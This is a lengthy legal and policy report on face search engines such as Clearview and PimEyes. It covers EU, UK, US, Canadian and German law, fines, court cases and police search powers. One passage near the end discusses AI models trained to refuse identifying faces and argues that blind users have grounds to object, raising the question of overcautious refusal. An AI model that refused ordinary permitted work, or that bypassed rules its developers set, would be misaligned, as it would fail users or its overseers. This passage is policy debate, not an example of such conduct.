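The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so a portrait on a staff page is personal data. Under Article 4(14), it becomes biometric data once somebody processes it by technical means that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. A search engine that computes a face embedding from the portrait is therefore handling biometric data, but the employer who only posts the photo is not.

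Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify people, with ten exceptions, most of them for matters such as medical care or employment law. A private face search engine could plausibly rely on only two: explicit consent, and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Engines that scrape the web don't ask for consent. The second exception requires the person in the picture to have published it, so it wouldn't cover the holder of the complaining account if another forum member posted the group photo from the keyboard meet-up.

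The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejects the exception even for selfies that people post themselves, where it looks stronger. In its guidelines on police face recognition, the EDPB says that publishing a photo does not also publish the biometric data that software can extract from it. A face search engine depends on extracting that data.

Even with an exception, the company needs a legal basis under Article 6. Without consent, it would usually claim a legitimate interest, which it has to weigh against the interests of the people in the photos. The French authority, CNIL, accepted that Clearview's photos were publicly accessible. It still ruled against the company, partly because people who appear on a website do not reasonably expect their pictures to supply a face recognition system for police.

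### A hundred million euros in fines

Four EU authorities have fined Clearview under the GDPR.

| Country | Year | Fine | Added for non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million in 2023 |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to about €5 million |

The Greek case began when a woman asked Clearview in March 2021 what data it held about her, according to Biometric Update's *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*. The authorities also ordered the company to stop collecting data about people in their countries, and the Italian, Greek and French authorities told it to delete the data it already had.

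The Austrian privacy group noyb puts the total at roughly 100 million euros, but the fines reach that figure only with the additional penalties. Clearview did not challenge any of these decisions in court, and there is no public sign that it has paid anything. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. The company says it has no office or customers in the EU. If so, European authorities have little to seize, and American courts do not normally collect penalties for foreign governments.

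Austria's authority issued a narrower order. It required Clearview to erase the complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing* notes that the order included no fine and no general ban, so every other Austrian would have to complain separately. Erasure is also hard to maintain because Clearview's software keeps collecting pictures. To keep the person out of the gallery, the company would have to recognise their face whenever it turned up again.

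In October 2025 noyb tried criminal law instead, asking Austrian prosecutors to investigate Clearview and its managers under section 63 of the country's data protection act, which carries up to a year in prison for certain misuse of personal data for gain or to cause harm. A criminal case could affect executives personally, especially if they travel to Europe, whereas a fine against the company has no effect while it stays away. But prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and they don't seem to have brought any.

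### Does British law reach an American company?

Clearview has contested its fine in only one European country, Britain. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, fined the company £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it already had. Since then, the courts have been considering whether the regulator had the power to do this.

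The UK GDPR, like the EU's, can apply to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside the territory. This is its territorial scope. Its material scope excludes some activities, such as national security, wherever they take place. Clearview can escape the regulation by winning on either territorial or material scope.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, where such appeals begin, found that Clearview was inside the regulation's territorial scope but outside its material scope. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that the company by then served only law enforcement and security agencies outside Britain and the EU, and their contractors, and that the tribunal held that the regulation did not cover processing for such clients.

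The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling on 6 October 2025. According to the official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the judges read the exclusion narrowly. It covers activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, and a private company does not fall within it just because its clients are foreign police.

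The judges also interpreted monitoring broadly. Software that collects, sorts and stores data about people can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching, as long as somebody may later use the result to profile them. A company that does no monitoring itself is also covered if its processing relates to monitoring by another organisation, such as a police force that uploads a photo.

Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, where a three-day hearing began on 19 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three issues, based on written arguments by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator. The court has to decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether work for foreign states is exempt. Privacy International argues that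 if Clearview itself monitors people, the company loses and the exemption for its clients no longer matters.

Clearview's best argument is that if an American police force may lawfully search for a suspect's face, a British regulator interferes with a foreign state's policing by ordering Clearview to delete its gallery. Privacy International replies that only states can claim the protection owed to states. Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities, which include collecting photos of British people long before any police force asks about them.

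The company also denies that it monitors behaviour and says that a deletion order could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Under a narrow definition of monitoring, a company that gathered billions of faces for another company to search would escape the regulation because it had never searched for anyone itself. The Upper Tribunal's reading prevents this, but it might also cover foreign services that sort data about British people for much milder purposes.

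The Court of Appeal seems not to have ruled yet. The Upper Tribunal confirmed only that the regulator had jurisdiction, though some headlines in 2025 reported that it had restored the fine. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which would still have to decide whether the fine and the order were justified. Even if Clearview loses in the Court of Appeal, it could therefore owe nothing for some time.

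### PimEyes and its changing address

PimEyes sells searches to anyone, so it cannot rely on an exemption for police work. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg (LfDI Baden-Württemberg) called the service alarming in a July 2020 statement. In May 2021 it opened proceedings against the company, which it announced in *Gesichtserkennung* (2021), and in late 2022 it began proceedings for a fine. No fine seems to have followed.

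Hamburg's data protection authority received a complaint about PimEyes in July 2020 and closed it in November 2025. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the authority agreed that the company had acted unlawfully and should have answered the complainant's request for access and deletion. But it only sent PimEyes an "information letter", because the company appeared to be in Dubai and did not reply to enquiries. During the proceedings, PimEyes had also claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize.

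The complainant sued the authority in April 2026. kantorkel (2026) argues in *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*, a post by the hacker association Chaos Computer Club, that the authority gave up merely because it suspected its measures would fail. The lawsuit does not ask the court to fine PimEyes, but if it succeeds, the authority will have to reconsider the complaint and probably take some effective measure.

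An order from the Hamburg authority may change nothing, because PimEyes doesn't answer. But noyb says the authority could act without an answer by freezing PimEyes' money in Europe, ordering its service providers to delete data, or proceeding directly against its managing director, who is in Georgia. PimEyes sells subscriptions to Germans, so a regulator could start with those payments, an option it lacks with Clearview.

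### The AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping

Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act seems to describe these galleries exactly. It prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or camera footage. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

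The ban applies only if an AI system is involved. A simple crawler that follows links and saves files might not count as one. PimEyes and Clearview also need neural networks to make the pictures searchable by face, but a company could argue that it scrapes with a simple crawler and uses AI only afterwards. The European Commission's guidelines leave some room for this argument, since they exclude scraping that involves no AI system.

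The ban applies only if the scraping is also untargeted. The guidelines compare untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as possible without aiming at anyone in particular. The ban covers a program that collects every face it finds for future customers, but not one that looks for pictures of one missing person. It applies whether or not a website has instructions blocking scrapers, and even if people posted the photos themselves.

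The result has to be a face recognition database. The guidelines treat a collection as one if it can be used to match faces, even if the owner also built it for another purpose. They exclude photo collections used to train AI models if nobody identifies the people in them. PimEyes' claim that its indexes contain general image features and no biometric data matters here too. But it will be hard to argue that a service that finds other photos of the same face doesn't match faces.

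The AI Act's ban might not apply to a company that stopped scraping but kept selling searches of its old gallery, because the company would no longer "create or expand" the gallery. The GDPR would still apply. For PimEyes and Clearview this is hypothetical, because a face search engine that never adds new photos gradually loses its value.

AlgorithmWatch (2025), a German group that studies automated decisions, reads the ban as having no exceptions for such databases. Nobody in Germany could enforce the ban until summer 2026, when the country made the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telephone and power networks, its supervisory authority for the act. Köver reports that the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes by October. It could investigate without a complaint, but declined to comment on current or planned proceedings. No authority elsewhere in the EU seems to have used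 the ban against a face search engine either.

EU lawmakers have worked on changes to the list of banned practices. *Ergänzung in der KI-Verordnung* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) discusses an addition that covers sexualised deepfakes made without consent and does not affect scraping.

### Illinois lets people sue

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, has cost face recognition companies more than any other American law. Before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written permission. It may not sell the scan. Photographs themselves are exempt, but courts have allowed claims over face scans made from photographs. The GDPR makes a similar distinction.

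Unlike the GDPR cases, these disputes do not depend on a regulator. Anyone whose rights a company has violated can sue for 1,000 dollars if the company was negligent, or 5,000 dollars if it acted recklessly or intentionally. They do not have to prove that they lost money. Few people would sue alone for these amounts, but millions can sue together in a class action. Facebook paid 650 million dollars over its photo-tagging feature, Google 100 million and TikTok 92 million.

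These sums could once be much higher, because the state's highest court had ruled that every scan was a separate violation. An app that negligently scanned one person's face 100 times could owe 100,000 dollars. In 2024 Illinois limited each person to a single recovery, which reduces that to 1,000 dollars. An April 2026 ruling, described in the law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), applied the limit to cases already pending.

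Even at the reduced sums, Clearview would owe a billion dollars if a court found that it had negligently scanned a million people from Illinois. That is more than four times what the company was worth in January 2024.

### The ACLU settlement and the class action

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in an Illinois court to change how it operated, and settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent, nationwide ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA, which would be nearly impossible with billions of strangers. It also agreed to let people from Illinois block their faces from search results, and to stop serving police and other government agencies in Illinois for five years.

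Before this settlement, Clearview's clients had included private companies such as the department store chain Macy's. Since the settlement at the latest, it has served only US government agencies and their contractors, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re: Clearview AI* (Seventh Circuit, 2026). A former partner who wants to unmask an anonymous account therefore cannot simply buy a Clearview search, but can still buy one from PimEyes, which was not part of the case.

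The courts combined other lawsuits into one class action, which sought money for everyone in the United States whose face was in the gallery. A retired judge who mediated the talks found that Clearview could not pay even tens of millions of dollars, so the two sides agreed to base the settlement on a share of the company. If Clearview went public or somebody bought it, the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake, about 51.75 million dollars at the company's January 2024 valuation. As a fallback, a court-appointed official could demand, by September 2027, 17 percent of Clearview's revenue from the date the settlement received final approval.

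Each person from Illinois would get ten shares of the money, each person from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. Suppose 100,000 people from Illinois, 200,000 from the other three states and 700,000 from elsewhere filed claims. There would be 2.7 million shares worth about $19 each, so before lawyers' fees, each person from Illinois would get about $192, each person from the other three states about $96, and everyone else about $19.

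All eight original representatives of the class refused to agree to the settlement, and the lawyers replaced them with four others. A district court gave it preliminary approval in June 2024 and final approval in March 2025. Two people who stood to get only one share appealed, with support from the consumer group Public Citizen. They objected that the settlement would not stop Clearview from doing anything, and that it would turn its victims into shareholders who profit when the company collects more faces. Several states backed them and asked that everyone in the country at least be given a way to opt out, as Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports.

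The Seventh Circuit threw out the approval on 13 July 2026, though for a different reason. Nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one share. The judges had no objection in principle to paying the class with a stake in the company. They also accepted the lack of restrictions on Clearview, because they doubted that most of the class could have won any. The claims not based on the Illinois law were new and untested, and Clearview had collected public photos without hacking anything.

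The parties can now negotiate again or go to trial. Class members have received nothing so far, and a large judgment could bankrupt Clearview and leave them with little. The gallery might still exist after a bankruptcy, because it could be the asset a buyer wants most.

### Texas collects from larger companies

Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can sue under it. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over Facebook's photo tagging. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in a settlement that also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

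In both cases, the companies had analysed photos in their own services rather than built a public face search engine, and both could afford to pay. A later change to Texas law applies more directly to scraping. Since January 2026, a company can't assume a person has consented just because their picture is on the internet, unless that person put it there. This exception is close to the European one for data that people have made public themselves, and it leaves pictures people post of themselves less protected than those posted by others.

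### Is a face embedding free speech?

Clearview's most ambitious American defence rests on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Anyone may look at public photos, compare them and tell a customer which ones seem to show the same person. Clearview says its software does the same thing faster. In a 2011 case about the sale of pharmacy records, the US Supreme Court held that creating and passing on information counts as speech. The argument is that if a state can forbid a company to analyse lawfully published pictures, it could also forbid a newspaper to do so.

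The ACLU, which normally defends free speech, answered that Clearview may collect and republish the photos but may not take a biometric measurement from them without permission. It compared taking such a measurement to lifting fingerprints from a glass someone left in a public place, because leaving the glass there does not mean consenting to be fingerprinted.

In August 2021 an Illinois state judge agreed with Clearview that making embeddings deserved some constitutional protection, because the company used them to produce information for its clients. But BIPA restricts how companies handle data, regardless of the message they want to express with it, so the judge applied a less strict test and found that the law met it. Clearview objected that it could not get consent from everyone it had scanned, but the judge did not think that having scanned billions of people without asking excused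 it from the requirement. A federal judge also rejected the free speech defence in February 2022.

Both rulings came early and let the cases continue. The ACLU settled before any appeal court could examine the defence, and the 2026 ruling on the class settlement did not depend on it. The class case is open again, so Clearview may still raise the defence before a higher court. It would be harder to dismiss if the law banned face search altogether instead of requiring consent.

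### Canada and China draw the line elsewhere

Canada has had more practical success than the EU, although it did not fine Clearview. The federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones found in 2021 that the company had carried out mass surveillance. Clearview had left the Canadian market during the investigation. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta then ordered it to stop collecting the faces of people in their provinces and to delete those it had. Clearview objected that it can't tell from a photo where somebody lives. A court in British Columbia upheld that province's order in December 2024.

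An Alberta court gave Clearview a partial win in May 2025. The province's rule required consent to use almost anything found online, and the judge held that this went too far because it would restrict ordinary search engines, which people need to find and share information. The judge changed the definition of public information but left the order against Clearview in place, since a company still needs a reasonable purpose. The ruling may be the most useful answer to the comparison with ordinary search engines, because it shows that a court can protect an index of web pages without protecting an index of faces.

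China controls face recognition mainly through consent and registration. Its privacy law generally requires separate consent to process biometric data, and rules in force since June 2025 require organisations that store the faces of at least 100,000 people to register with the authorities. A private engine like PimEyes would have trouble meeting these conditions. People in China may still be easy to identify, because the government has vast collections of faces of its own.

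### Do public photos belong to everyone?

One argument for allowing these engines is that the pictures are already public. A person who finds a staff portrait breaks no rule, and ordinary search engines copy the same page. Face search also has benefits. The district court in the American class action noted that Clearview's database had helped solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people. And if every country could order a company to delete its residents' faces, the company would have to collect more data to find out where billions of people live.

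Opponents argue that a search engine connects pictures as well as copying them. Ten photos on ten obscure pages reveal little separately, but together they can show a person's friends, religion and political views, as the Seventh Circuit acknowledged. People can't change their face the way they can change a password, and many never posted the photos themselves. The gallery also exposes everyone in it to false matches.

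Under current European law, the second case is much stronger. The rules specifically cover extracting biometric data, so it is not enough that the photos were public. The benefits to police may justify a database with strict rules about who can search it, but they do little to justify one that any subscriber can search. Clearview's objection about jurisdiction is more serious than its defence of scraping, and it is the one now before the Court of Appeal.

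In most American states, face search engines have the better legal position. The Seventh Circuit said that the objectors in the Clearview class action could not name any statute that the company's current practices clearly violate. Clearview has let people opt out, or stopped doing business, in states where a new biometric law required it. New York's senate passed such a law in June 2026, but it was not yet in force when the court ruled. To opt out, people have to know that the company exists and usually have to send it another picture of their face.

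### Have the fines and bans shrunk any gallery?

Clearview's gallery has grown throughout its legal troubles.

| Date | Images in Clearview's gallery | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 3 billion | First lawsuits |
| May 2023 | Over 30 billion | Fines in Italy, Greece, France and Britain |
| 2024 | 50 billion | Dutch fine |
| October 2025 | Over 60 billion | British regulator wins on jurisdiction |

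More recent counts exceed 70 billion. PimEyes grew from 100 million faces in 2018 to 900 million in 2020, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg, and now refers to 3.5 billion indexes. Most of these numbers come from the companies themselves, and we can't tell from them how much larger the galleries would have been without legal pressure. But nothing in them suggests that a European order has removed many faces.

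Legal action has done more to limit who can search. Clearview gave up its private clients in the United States and left Canada, and British and European police forces can no longer buy its service. Its remaining customers keep it in business. Cushing and Masnick report on the news site Techdirt that US immigration enforcement was still spending money on Clearview in July 2026. PimEyes has no comparable limit on its customers.

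Facebook's gallery is the clearest example of one that did shrink. In November 2021, the same year a court approved its $650 million settlement in Illinois, the company switched off face recognition in photos and said it would delete the embeddings of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear rules, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason. Facebook also had a lot to lose, because it had offices, revenue and millions of users in places where people could sue it. It could remove face recognition and still have a business, whereas Clearview and PimEyes sell little else.

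## Who may search for a face, and what limits apply to the police?

European law is stricter with companies that collect images of faces than with people who search for a face. Data protection law may not cover a private search unless the searcher publishes the result. Police need a legal basis, and German governments have been trying since 2024 to create one for police face searches of the open web. In the United States, immigration officers already use phones to scan people's faces in the street.

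### When a private search stops being private

The GDPR does not apply to what individuals do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. If a member of the keyboard forum uploads the meet-up photo to a face search engine out of curiosity, learns a name and tells nobody, she could probably claim this household exemption. The exemption does not extend to companies that supply the means for private searches, such as the one running the search engine.

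The EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it denied the exemption to a Swedish woman who had written about fellow parish volunteers on a web page that anyone could read. In 2014 it denied the exemption to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. The forum member would therefore lose the exemption if she posted the name openly. The camera case could also support the argument that searching billions of strangers' faces is never purely personal, but no court seems to have decided that.

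An employer looking for the author of the complaints has no such exemption. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), an analysis by the German parliament's research service, explains that the Act's duties for users of AI systems exclude personal, non-professional use.

Criminal law mostly concerns what a searcher does after finding a name. In Germany, spreading someone's personal data in a way that exposes them to serious crimes, such as assault, can bring up to two years in prison, or three if the data were not publicly accessible. Stalking laws usually require repeated conduct, so one search by a former partner would rarely be enough. In the Netherlands, however, it has been a crime since 2024 to obtain someone's identifying data in order to intimidate them, so the search itself can be an offence. Prosecutors still have to prove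 that purpose, which is difficult before the searcher has used the result.

### What the search engines and AI companies allow

PimEyes presents its service as a way for people to find their own pictures and requires customers to confirm that they will use it lawfully. The company does not check that the uploaded face belongs to the customer. It could do so with a video selfie like Tinder's, but it would then have another face to store and would lose customers who want to look up somebody else. The check would also stop a woman from searching for the man who is blackmailing her.

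PimEyes can screen uploads. In 2023 it began blocking searches for faces that its software judged to be children's, and said it had banned more than 200 accounts over such searches. An adult whose former partner uploads her photo has no comparable protection, although she can ask PimEyes to remove her face from its results.

Some developers of vision-language models have trained them not to name people from their faces. When OpenAI released image input for GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify a person. In 2024, Anthropic published instructions for its Claude models to behave as if they could not recognise faces, but to use a name if they wished when it appeared in the picture, such as in a caption. Blind users have a good argument against such rules, because sighted people can recognise a celebrity or a friend in a photo without asking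 anyone's permission.

These rules make casual identification harder but leave other routes open. A model that refuses to name a face may still identify where the photo was taken, as OpenAI's o3 did in tests by Luo and colleagues. The rules also differ between companies, and nobody can enforce them on a model that runs on a searcher's own computer. Someone who has paid for a face search engine does not need a chatbot to recognise the face.

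### Three German bills

German investigators may already compare a suspect's photo with pictures on the web, but only by hand and with ordinary search engines. In May 2026 the federal government sent three bills to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, that would let authorities use specialised software.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026) would add section 98d to the Code of Criminal Procedure, for solving crimes. Its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) would add section 9a to the law on the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which supports other police forces. The government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren* (2026) would add section 39a to the same law, for preventing international terrorism.

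| | Section 98d | Section 9a | Section 39a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the search | A suspected offence of considerable significance | Such an offence, suspected or expected | A terrorist threat |
| Who authorises it | A prosecutor; in an emergency, investigators, with a prosecutor's decision within 48 hours | A court if a body outside the EU runs the search; otherwise no outside approval | Same as section 9a |
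| Data without a concrete lead | Immediate deletion | Immediate deletion | Immediate deletion |

Sections 98d and 9a require an offence that is also serious in the particular case. They cite the list of crimes for which police may tap telephones, but only as examples, so other serious offences can qualify. The list includes murder and incitement to hatred, an offence that people often commit from anonymous accounts. An employer's complaint about rude posts should not be enough.

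All three sections allow a search only if other methods would be hopeless or much harder. Police who want to know who runs an account can often ask the platform, so a face search should normally come later. Police may also search for people who are not suspects. Section 98d covers witnesses, and section 9a allows searches to identify or locate people such as victims and contacts of suspects, unless their own interests outweigh the need for the search.

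The German federal government counts a web page as public even if visitors must register or pay to see it. The search power does not cover private messages or posts for a limited, controlled circle, so a photo shown only to approved followers should be safe from it. The power also covers voice recordings but excludes live streams and webcams, including webcams that upload still pictures in quick succession.

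After a match under section 98d, officers must compare the faces themselves and check that the picture found online is not AI-generated. They must also keep the match and its web address in the case file, where the defence can later challenge it. Everything else collected for the comparison, including face embeddings, must be deleted immediately. The bill sets no separate time limit for data that contain a lead in this or another case. Those data fall under the ordinary rules for criminal files and may be kept much longer.

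### What the government and the experts say

The government argues that searching by hand requires too many staff and can fail when there are too many pictures. It concedes that an automated search affects many people who have nothing to do with the crime, but says the intrusion is lighter because the comparison takes seconds and the software deletes every face that does not match before anyone sees it. It takes this reasoning from a 2018 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court on cameras that read number plates.

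The Bundestag first debated the plans on 8 July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). On 21 September, its interior committee heard eight experts, whose views ranged from approval to complete rejection, as the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) reports. Köver (2026) writes in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that almost everyone except the police representatives wanted changes, and some wanted parliament to drop the plans.

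The BKA's vice-president said the powers were up to date and praised the bills for not prescribing a technology. A police union representative said the bills clearly separate public data from private communication and allow access to sensitive data only for a specific reason and under set conditions.

Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at a federal university for public administration, rejected the comparison with number plates because faces are especially sensitive data. He also found the conditions and safeguards too weak. The two searches also work differently, since a plate reader checks passing cars against a list of wanted ones, while a web search checks one wanted face against pictures of everyone it can find, from any place or time.

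In April, AlgorithmWatch had already asked the government to withdraw the drafts. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, say the powers violate EU law and call for a ban on mass biometric recognition by public and private bodies. At the hearing, Sombetzki added that the duty to delete would achieve nothing in practice. People would have to assume the database contained their faces, and might withdraw from public life for fear of attracting police attention.

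The three bills do not seem to have had a final vote since the hearing. Four days after it, parliament passed a different law, a reform of the Federal Police Act that allows live face recognition, as taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reported after a first vote in July. The Bundestag had to repeat that vote, and ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026) reports that the reform received the required majority on 25 September. The Bundesrat approved it the same day, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). Live recognition compares people in front of a camera with wanted persons, whereas the three bills concern pictures already on the web.

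### Can police search the web without building a banned database?

A member of the Bundestag asked its research service whether police could search the web without a database, which would let them avoid the AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping. The service examined an expert report written for AlgorithmWatch, consulted three more experts, and published its answer in January 2026. It assessed drafts from June 2025, but the current bills raise the same technical problem.

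The simplest method would be a live search. Software would visit web pages one after another, compute an embedding for each face it found, compare it with the suspect's, and then delete the embedding. If it processed 1,000 pictures a second, ten billion pictures would take about 116 days, and the next case would have to start from the beginning. By the end of the search, many pages would have changed, and some websites would have blocked the software.

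Limiting the search to one platform may still leave billions of pictures to compare. Few platforms let outside programs query their pictures, and those that do restrict access. Police could also compare only the faces in results from an ordinary image search engine, but these engines do not compare faces themselves, so the results would probably not include the right person.

The experts agreed that a practical search needs an index prepared in advance, which works as a database even if it contains only embeddings. Verification doesn't need an index, but it works only when police already have a candidate. The Bundestag's research service adds that police may accept a slower and less complete search than a paying customer would. If other evidence limits the search to a small group, even an inefficient method may be useful.

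A database does not automatically break the AI Act. If police built a new one for each case and limited it to a particular group, the scraping would count as targeted, though the research service doubts that this is practical. The exception for scraping without AI could also cover a broad collection, if conventional software prepared the pictures too. The drafts were too vague about the technology for the service to say whether they would comply, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. The Act's exception for national security may cover tools used only against terrorism, but not ordinary criminal investigations.

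Section 98d also forbids a permanent database of faces for use in later cases. Police would have to rebuild their collection for every search or use somebody else's. The BKA's vice-president favours using an outside provider such as PimEyes, so that the BKA would not have to collect and store the pictures itself. Köver objects that such providers break the AI Act too, so the police would be relying on the providers' violation.

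It is less clear whether a police force would itself violate the Act by buying a search. The force could argue that it only searches an existing gallery without adding to it, but that reading would let authorities benefit from the collections the ban is meant to prevent.

The bills set stricter conditions for using search providers outside the EU. Under sections 9a and 39a, the BKA can use a provider in the EU if it could not do the search itself, or could do so only with disproportionate effort. If the provider is outside the EU, the search must also serve national security, and a court must approve it. In an emergency the BKA's president can order the search, but the order lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai when Hamburg's regulator closed its case, so the stricter rules would apply unless the company moved back to Poland.

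In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about 250,000 euros, because officers had used Clearview's scraped gallery without legal authority. The German bills would provide a legal basis in national law, but that would not protect the police if the search violated EU law.

### What the AI Act requires after a match

The AI Act allows police to identify people from recordings, subject to conditions. Under Article 26(10), a judge or an administrative authority must approve a targeted search for a suspect or convicted offender in advance or within 48 hours. If they refuse, police must stop the search and delete the data. Each search must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and police must document it and include it in annual reports to the regulators.

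The approval rule does not apply when police first identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exception would often cover a search to name an unknown account holder suspected of a crime. Section 98d is stricter on this point because it requires a prosecutor's order even for a first identification.

Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based only on the software's result. Article 14(5) also requires two trained people to check a match separately, unless this is disproportionate under the law. The second check could catch one reviewer's careless mistake, but both reviewers might accept the same lookalike.

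According to the German government, the rules in the EU's AI Act on identifying people after the fact apply from August 2026. They may take effect later, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include systems for this kind of identification.

### Face scans by US immigration officers

No U.S. federal law requires a warrant for a face search, and agencies have often started using the software before setting rules for it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that staff at several law enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 searches on outside services, including Clearview, before their agencies required any training. In September 2025, ICE bought $3.75 million of Clearview searches to investigate child sexual exploitation and assaults on officers.

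ICE also uses an app called Mobile Fortify, which the news site 404 Media revealed in June 2025. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app compares it with government photos, such as those taken when people enter the country. It can return a name, a date of birth and information about immigration status. The app does not search photos scraped from social media, so it does not directly identify anonymous accounts. But an officer who gets a name this way can then use it to search for the person's accounts, and Clearview's InquiryIQ is designed to automate that search.

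According to an internal government document published by 404 Media, people cannot refuse a face scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of US citizens. The senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee said ICE had told his staff that officers could trust a match over a birth certificate. In Oregon, an officer scanned a detained woman twice, and the app returned two different wrong names. This shows why a match should not outweigh documents, though one case cannot establish an error rate.

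In late 2025 the government released a second app, Mobile Identify, for local police who help enforce immigration law. It told officers whether to contact ICE about a person but didn't show them the person's name. The app disappeared from Google's app store about a month later, without a clear public explanation. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago challenged the use of Mobile Fortify as part of a wider lawsuit about immigration enforcement.

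State laws set firmer limits, but mainly on state and local police. A state generally cannot stop a federal officer from using a federal app. Montana generally requires a warrant for a face search. Maryland allows searches only for listed serious crimes, and police there cannot use a match as their only grounds for an arrest. Some cities ban police face recognition, but *The Washington Post* found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

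### What can someone do after a wrong or unlawful search?

In the EU, anyone can ask a face search engine what data it has about them, demand deletion, complain to a regulator and sue for compensation, including for distress. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court held that losing control of one's data is itself a form of damage and suggested that about 100 euros could be appropriate. A claim that small is hardly worth bringing against a company that does not answer letters. Deletion also does not undo an identification that someone, such as a former partner, has already made.

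A person whom strangers wrongly name can also sue whoever published the accusation, and Illinois has had a law against doxxing since 2024. If the publisher is anonymous, the victim may have to ask a court to make the platform reveal who runs the account.

The German bill on criminal procedure requires the authorities to notify the person whose biometric data they used for the search, although existing law lets them delay this to protect an investigation. That person then has two weeks to ask a court to review the search. The duty does not seem to cover the people whom a false match harms most. If police search with a photo of an unknown robber and the software finds an innocent lookalike, the data used for the search are the robber's, so the lookalike may not learn of the match until officers come to their home.

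Someone wrongly held in custody in Germany can claim lost earnings and a fixed sum for each day, which a 2020 reform set at 75 euros. At that rate, someone jailed for 17 months, as in the St. Louis case, would receive roughly 39,000 euros on top of lost earnings.

Americans can sue local police for violating their constitutional rights, and a successful case can lead to large payments. Detroit paid 300,000 dollars in 2024 to settle with a man arrested after a false match. It also agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face search alone, or on a photo line-up that followed directly from one. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that a defendant was entitled to details of the software that had identified him, including its error rates. These rights help only people who know that police used face recognition, and many states do not require police to tell them.

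Claims against federal officers are harder because the Supreme Court has left very little room to sue them personally for violating the Constitution. A victim usually has to claim compensation from the government instead, under a law with many exceptions. Someone detained by immigration officers after a wrong match can ask a federal judge to order their release. The Privacy Act lets people demand corrections to federal records, but it protects only citizens and permanent residents, so a visitor released from detention has no right under it to correct the record. Agencies can also exempt many law enforcement files from the act.
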